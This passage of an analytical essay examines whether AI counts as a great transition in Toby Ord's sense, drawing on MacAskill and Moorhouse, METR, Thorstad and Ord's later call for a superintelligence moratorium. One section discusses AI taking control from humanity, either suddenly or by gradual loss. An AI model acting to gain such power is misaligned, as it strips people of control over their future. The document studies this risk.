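The most detailed argument of this kind is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025). Will MacAskill is a philosopher who launched the charity pledge Giving What We Can with Ord. He and Fin Moorhouse note that human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. By their estimates from early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing 2.5-fold a year, and running a model of a given ability was becoming about ten times more efficient each year. At those rates, the number of AI researchers of a given quality could grow 25-fold a year. Once AI did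 as much research as people, total research effort would grow at close to the rate of AI research effort.

Adding researchers doesn't bring proportionally more discoveries, because the easier ones have already been made and people working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects and calculate that a century of progress in ten years would take roughly a 600-fold increase in research effort, close to a doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year after AI reaches parity with humans, which is a ten-million-fold increase over the decade. Effort could therefore grow far more slowly than they estimate and still produce a century of progress in ten years.

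One objection is that research takes more than thinking. Drug trials take years, and laboratories need equipment and people to run it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that abundant AI labour could design better experiments, get more out of old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They multiply the required increase by another ten to allow for these delays, and still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. They add that mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments could keep the average rate of progress high enough even if medicine and particle physics did not advance.

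That last reply is a large concession. A hundred years of mathematics without any medicine would add much less to humanity's power than the last hundred years did. As with British cotton, rapid growth in one part may barely increase the total. The tenfold allowance is also a guess, and if some step can't go any faster, more thinking won't make up for it.

Ord has doubts about an earlier step, an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each generation speeds up work on the next. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80,000 Hours, 2026), which summarises a July 2026 interview, reports that he thinks this is possible but unlikely. AI already helps with programming, but programming may not be what holds AI research back. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice the important conceptual problems and invent new designs, and he had not seen AI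 do these things. Even if AI could do all of them, each improvement might be harder than the last, so that progress levelled off.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give roughly even odds that such a feedback loop would keep accelerating, but their conservative scenario doesn't assume one. Ord's doubts about an explosion therefore don't undermine their main argument. His doubts about whether AI can do all of a researcher's job are more damaging, because the argument applies only once AI research effort matches human research effort.

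### The evidence so far

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that month that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. They said that if the trend held, within three to six years AI would be able to do many tasks that take human experts up to a month. Ord points out that even a perfect extrapolation wouldn't give a date for AGI, because nobody knows what time horizon AGI would need.

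AI has also produced new mathematics. By July 2026 it had disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof, which Ord found impressive, connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related, giving mathematicians new ideas to borrow.

Economic output shows nothing comparable. US output per hour has grown by about 2 per cent a year on average since the Second World War, which doubles it about every 35 years.

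So far AI looks more like a change in how people gain knowledge than in how they produce things, so the Scientific Revolution is the better comparison. Both also depend on testing ideas and discarding the failures. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord thinks AI improved so much in mathematics and programming because developers could train it by trial and error. The AI tries a problem, a check shows whether the answer is right, and training reinforces whatever worked. Few other skills can be trained this way. For example, an AI learning to run a profitable café by trial and error would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

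But proving things is only part of gaining knowledge. Ord pointed out in the same interview that mathematicians also choose which questions are interesting and invent new concepts, as Claude Shannon did when he founded information theory. The unit-distance result shows that AI can answer a very hard question, but it is weaker evidence that AI can choose interesting ones, because Erdős posed the problem in 1946.

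Slow growth in output can't settle whether a great transition has begun. On Crafts and Harley's estimates, British output per person grew so slowly during the Industrial Revolution that an observer in 1800 with perfect statistics could have missed it. But output could also grow this slowly without a transition, and anyone can explain away slow growth by saying that the gains are still to come. That explanation will become less convincing if AI keeps solving famous problems for another ten years and output per hour is still growing by 2 per cent a year.

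Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would expect such a delay. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform society as electricity did, at a pace that depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Factory owners waited decades for large gains from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will leap to a superintelligence beyond human control, and expect people to spend more of their working time supervising AI. They also warn that AI's scores on standard tests are a poor guide to its usefulness in real work. Ord similarly suggests that even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate, without the practical knowledge to run a large company. He thinks it could take anywhere from six months to twenty years to catch up, depending on the job.

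MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that people and institutions won't speed up much. But MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that technology will advance faster than people and institutions can keep up, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that institutions will slow the effects of technology. Both could be right in different cases. A hospital can't adopt a new treatment until regulators, doctors and insurers accept it, but a hacker can use a new tool without anyone's permission.

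Robots could remove some of the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if AI and robots could replace nearly all skilled workers, factories could build more factories without waiting for people, and production would also accelerate. They expected this to start gradually because people would have to help build the first capable robots. In early 2025 they rated general-purpose robots about as dexterous as "an extremely drunk person".

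None of this disqualifies AI, because Ord's definition doesn't require a transition to happen at any particular speed. If AI permanently raised the rate at which people made useful discoveries, and later history depended on it, it would be a great transition even if the effects took a century to spread. As of late 2026, there is good evidence of acceleration in mathematics and software, but little in production. As with farming, people will be able to judge only later whether AI shaped everything that followed.

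### Who would hold the power

Ord's definition refers to "our" accumulation of power. The power gained through farming, science and industry was clearly humanity's, because people decided how to use it. An ox added to a farmer's strength, but the farmer decided where to plough, and even the atomic bomb was used only when a person chose to use it. AI could make such choices itself. In chapter 1, Ord writes of passing "this mantle to our machines", where the mantle is humanity's unmatched mental abilities.

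Earlier transitions took power away from many people. Industrial empires conquered societies that had no factories, and the conquered might reasonably deny that they shared in humanity's growing power. But the power stayed with some group of humans, and others could later win a share of it.

Whether AI could hold power depends partly on what kind of system it is. In 2020 Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would worry much less about a very intelligent system that only answered questions, if nobody could or would turn it into an agent, because it would be nothing like a rival species. The models METR tests do more than answer questions, since they carry out long tasks without supervision. But a person sets each task, and working unsupervised isn't the same as having aims of their own.

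If AI remains under human direction, it could meet both of Ord's conditions and count as another great transition. But if AI takes control, it fails the first condition as he worded it, because the growing power is no longer ours, and meets the second more completely than farming or industry did. It might not be obvious which was happening. The chapter 5 pages in *The best way so far to explain AI risk* mention both a sudden seizure of control and a gradual loss of it, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems. Energy use, economic output and the pace of discovery could all rise during that gradual loss, as they would in a great transition that left humans in charge.

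## What the scheme implies for existential risk and the long-term future

Ord argues that the three revolutions made humanity powerful enough to destroy itself, but its wisdom has not kept up, so the risk of an irreversible mistake has grown. In his view, humanity must lower that risk within a few centuries or lose its future, so the people alive in this period will largely decide whether humanity has a long future.

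### Ord's estimates

Ord estimates the existential risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Part of his evidence is that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk had been 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about one in 500 million. Survival alone shows only that the risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. Mammal species typically last about 10,000 centuries, which supports Ord's lower estimate.

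Human-made risks have no such record, and Ord's figures for them are judgements. He guesses that the total existential risk was about 1 in 100 in the twentieth century and is about 1 in 6 in this one. He puts the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at 10 to 50 per cent. His figure for the twentieth century is still only about 1 in 100 because he thinks humanity would probably have survived such a war.

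Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century from AI that does not share human goals at 1 in 10. He explained this number to Wiblin and colleagues as a 50 per cent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity, multiplied by a 20 per cent chance that they then lose control of the future. He puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each.

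AI makes up about three fifths of Ord's estimate of total existential risk, and AI and engineered pandemics together make up four fifths. The three revolutions explain how humanity became powerful, but Ord's estimate of the danger depends mostly on forecasts about these two technologies. Someone who accepted his other figures but thought AI posed almost no risk would put the total at about 1 in 15.

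If the risk of existential catastrophe is 1 in 6 per century, the chance of avoiding one is about 40 per cent over five centuries, about 16 per cent over ten, and less than 3 per cent over twenty. If the risk is 1 in 100, the chance is 90 per cent over ten centuries and 50 per cent over 69. Ord accepts that at this lower risk the dangerous period could last a very long time. His claim that the Precipice can last only a few centuries therefore depends on his estimate of 1 in 6 being roughly right.

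The inference from growing power to growing risk is also weaker than it looks, because Ord has no measure of wisdom to compare with the growth of power. People have sometimes learned to handle nuclear weapons better. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line after the Cuban missile crisis, and the world's stock of warheads shrank for decades after 1986. But these improvements came after the danger had appeared, and Ord worries that humanity can't learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens.

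### Why high risk can weaken the case for reducing it

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the seemingly obvious view that a higher risk gives us more reason to reduce it. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) starts from a simple model that Ord helped to devise, and a later version, *High risk, low reward*, develops the argument.

In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent and nearly a thousand centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

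Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, while leaving later risks alone, gains a tenth of a century whatever the size of the risk. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the cut raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. Surviving is worth five centuries, counting this one, so the gain is a tenth of a century. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a century, the cut raises the chance of survival by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but surviving is worth a thousand centuries, so the gain is the same.

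Ord had worked this out himself, and told Wiblin and colleagues that it should trouble people who ignore existential risk because they think it is small. Thorstad argues that a tenth of a century is valuable but not astronomically so, and that a project with a one in a trillion chance of saving humanity might do less good than lifting a few people out of poverty. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) counts ignoring background risk among the common errors in such calculations.

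Even if value grows from century to century, reducing existential risk can still be worth less than the present century. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth only half of the present century. Cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth is worth five ninths of the present century.

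A large fall in risk after a short dangerous period makes far more difference. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after Sagan's phrase. For a risk of 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period, he calculates that cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth the following number of present centuries:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
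|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Ord hopes for a larger fall in risk than any in the table. If the risk were 1 in 6 per century for three centuries and one in a million per century afterwards, the same cut would be worth more than 11,000 centuries. Nearly all of that value comes from the later safety, so Ord needs a reason to expect the risk to fall that far.

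Thorstad thinks Ord's appeal to growing wisdom is "thin on details". For example, Ord hopes that humanity will become more united. But several countries each contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would protect at most twenty times as many people as each of them does. Even if risk fell in proportion, it would fall from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, which is only the top row of the table. Governments could also give more weight to future generations, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids but probably not from a hostile superintelligence or an engineered disease, either of which could reach Mars.

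The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that risk will fall. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries tend to leave others to pay for global safety.

These are good reasons to doubt that risk will fall, but only very strong doubt would defeat Ord's argument. Even if the fall he hopes for had only a 10 per cent chance of happening, the expected value of the cut in risk would still be more than 1,000 centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

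Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage the risks. If AI did this, the transition to it would be even more important, although such a power could create the permanent tyranny that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe.

### Whether this is the most influential time

In 2019 MacAskill questioned whether we live at the most important moment in history, since this would be a remarkable coincidence if history might last a million centuries. Wiblin and colleagues put this doubt to Ord the next year. If we start by giving each century an equal chance of being the most influential, we would need extremely strong evidence to conclude that it is this one, and people are easily biased about their own time. MacAskill put the existential risk this century at under 1 per cent.

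Ord replied that this reasoning proves too much. If humanity died out this century and could have prevented it, this would very plausibly be the most influential century. Assuming a one in a million chance that this century is the most influential therefore makes such an extinction almost impossible before anyone has considered the evidence on threats such as nuclear weapons or pandemics.

Ord also rejects giving every century an equal chance of being the most influential. Humanity can go extinct only once and may need to reach lasting safety only once, so if either happens early, no later century can be the decisive one. Earlier centuries should therefore get more of the probability. About 5 per cent of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, and he gets a starting probability of about 1 in 20 that this is the most influential time. Even someone who gave his approach only a 10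 per cent chance of being right would arrive at about 1 in 200.

But when Ord's method is applied to the past, it gives a probability of perhaps 99.999 per cent that the most influential time is already over. Ord called this the best objection and doesn't believe the result. He answers that early humans had little power to affect the distant future, so their centuries should count for less.

That is a reasonable answer, and it brings in the history of the great transitions, since the growth of power separates our position from a forager's. But if we adjust the early centuries for power, we should also ask whether later people will be more powerful still, and 1 in 20 is then no longer an obvious starting point. Ord can accept that uncertainty because the book makes a narrower claim, that this period matters because the risk is unusually high. MacAskill had also softened his position by the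 time of the interview.

### Existential security and the long reflection

Ord wants humanity to reach what he calls existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low, before it decides what to do with the future. People would have to deal with the present dangers and build norms and institutions that prevent new ones. He thinks this is more feasible now than it was five centuries ago, when Europeans had only just crossed the Atlantic and nobody could have built global institutions.

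When asked how low existential risk should go, Ord gave one in a million per century as an example, which would let humanity last about a million centuries on average. He would prefer the risk to keep falling. If it started at one in a million and fell by 1 per cent every century, the total risk over all future time would be about 1 in 10,000.

Ord's estimate of the natural risk alone is a hundred times higher than one in a million, so humanity can't become that safe by giving up technology. It would need new ways to survive natural disasters, and these can create new dangers. A system able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and Ord thinks developing such a system now might do more harm than good.

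Once humanity is safe, Ord wants a "long reflection" on which future would be best. He thinks moral philosophers have mostly studied wrong actions and bad outcomes, and know much less about the best things people could achieve. Scientists, engineers, economists and political theorists would also have to work out which futures are possible. Ord thinks most of this can wait, because a safe humanity would have as much time as it needed.

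Ord's plan requires people to avoid irreversible choices for a long time while they think, even if some are already sure what they want. Leaving so much until later may also be risky. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes working on how good the future will be if humanity survives, alongside work to prevent extinction. If people make lasting decisions during an AI transition, some of the thinking Ord's plan postpones will have to come before his period of safety.

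### Whether to speed up a transition

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord shows that even if human life tends to get better, the value of bringing the improvements forward depends on how history ends.

Suppose history ends at time T, and a burst of progress puts everything, including science, wealth and morals, one year ahead of where it would have been. If T stays fixed, humanity loses a year at today's quality of life and gains a year at the quality it would have reached just after T. If T also comes a year earlier, humanity loses the year at today's quality and gains nothing.

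For example, suppose humanity has four decades left, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 10. If progress comes a decade earlier and the end date stays the same, the four decades are worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 14. If the end also comes a decade earlier, humanity has only three decades, worth 2, 3 and 4. The total falls to 9 because losing a decade outweighs the improvement in the other three.

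If the Sun burning out or an asteroid strike ends humanity, the end date is fixed regardless of when progress comes. Nuclear war, exhausted resources or a fatal invention might come sooner if progress came sooner. In the small case, advancing progress is worthwhile if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the end date is fixed. Ord notes that a 10 per cent chance is enough if the final years are ten times as good as today's, but the chance has to be above 91 per cent if they are only a tenth better.

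Ord doesn't decide which kind of ending is more likely. But he estimates that human-made risks are far larger than natural ones this century, so for the near future he has more reason than most to worry that progress will make humanity end sooner.

A lasting acceleration, such as a great transition, has larger effects, and it can lower or raise the total depending on whether it brings the end forward. If progress permanently doubled in speed and the end came at the same stage of development, people would spend half as long at each level, and the total in the small case would fall from 10 to 5. If the end date stayed fixed, they would pass through eight levels in the same four decades, and the total would rise to 18.

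Speed can also reduce risk when the danger comes from time spent in a bad situation, such as one where two hostile countries have large nuclear arsenals, because people get out of it sooner. But taking a single dangerous step earlier, such as building the first superintelligence, does not make it safer. Ord suggests advancing moral and institutional progress ahead of the most dangerous technologies, and perhaps delaying technological progress. This follows from his worry about power and wisdom.

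### The people who live through it

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay written in reply to Ord, challenges his premise that long-term progress has made life better. It accepts the long-run gains but argues that the largest technological changes harmed most of the people they first affected, sometimes for generations. Its examples include the poor health of early farmers and the rise in death rates, especially among children, in Britain's industrial towns in the mid-nineteenth century. New ways of producing things or organising people tend to help the powerful first, whereas vaccines and sanitation helped ordinary people directly.

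The evidence for the essay's argument is thin. The essay admits that agriculture and industry inspired the argument, so they can't also test it. Its longer list of harmful changes, which adds writing, metalworking and electronics, came from asking ChatGPT an admittedly leading question. The essay also counts about ten thousand years, almost the whole agricultural age, as the harmful phase of farming. One reader replied that cities had been deadly since Roman times and that child labour was already normal before factories, so industry didn't create all the suffering associated with it.

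Even so, as the objection shows, Ord's totals leave out who gains and who loses. If the four decades in the small case were worth 2, 1, 3 and 4, life would get worse before it got better, and the total would still be 10. If people then advanced progress by a decade and the end date stayed fixed, the values would become 1, 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 13. The future as a whole would gain, but people living in the first decade would get half of what they would have had. Someone who cares equally about all generations might accept this, but the people in that decade would have an obvious reason to refuse, and nobody in the later decades could compensate them.

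The essay gives 2 to 1 odds that, even if superintelligence has led to a moderately good future by 2040, people will widely agree that there was a period when AI was clearly harmful overall. That period might be much shorter than the harmful periods of the farming and industrial revolutions, but a year could be long enough for a nuclear war or an engineered plague.

### Ord's changing view of AI

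In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reviewed how the risks had changed since he wrote *The Precipice*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions path now looked unlikely and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how much the climate would warm. He thought nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the likelihood of a new arms race. For pandemics and AI, he saw large changes but no clear overall direction. He gave no new numbers, because his old ones were round figures and none of the risks had moved far enough to change them.

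When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the leading AI systems were agents that learned to win games, and it was hard to see how anyone would teach such a system human values. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which were not inherently agents, so the danger he had focused on no longer applied directly. They had also learned a great deal about human morality from books and websites, so the remaining difficulty was "making them care" about it. He thought their abilities might plateau near the human level because they learned from human writing.

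Ord worried that the race to build powerful AI now involved some of the world's largest companies, which he thought understood the risks less well than the specialist laboratories did. But governments had begun to act, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England.

Some of Ord's reasons for reassurance have since weakened. Developers have built language models into agents, as he expected they could. In mathematics and programming, training by trial and error has taken the models beyond imitating human text.

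By July 2026 Ord supported a moratorium on superintelligence. According to 80,000 Hours, he prefers a moratorium to a pause because development restarts automatically after a pause, whereas a moratorium stays in place until society decides there is a good case for lifting it. He hasn't settled whether it should limit what AI can do, how much its abilities may grow in a year, or how much computing power people may use to have AI improve AI.

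A yearly limit on AI progress would be a direct response to Ord's worry about power and wisdom. He fears that even without a full intelligence explosion, five years of progress could happen in one. Society would then miss the smaller accidents that usually teach people to regulate a technology, and safety work could fall behind.

Ord also argues that superintelligence lacks legitimacy. He thinks it would be extraordinarily hard to justify building it if less than half of humanity wanted it, and that Silicon Valley should not make the decision for everyone else. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Under this argument, the people living through a transition should have a say in whether it happens, which the totals in his model of progress do not account for. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence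 research* describes a similar demand from a coalition of scientists, politicians and religious leaders to stop development until scientists agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

A moratorium would need China and the United States each to trust that the other was complying. Ord thinks people dismiss this possibility too quickly. During the Cold War, the superpowers cut nuclear bombers in half and left the pieces where spy planes could see them, and he suggests that countries could destroy matching numbers of AI chips. He also thinks people can come to regard some research as wrong, as most scientists do with human cloning, so a ban wouldn't depend entirely on inspectors.

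These proposals are far more specific than the general growth in wisdom that Thorstad criticised, although they cover only one technology. A moratorium could still backfire, because computing power might accumulate during it and many developers might wait just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. Ord replies that governments could also restrict the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment, and that a long moratorium might become easier to maintain as people got used to it and investors lost interest.
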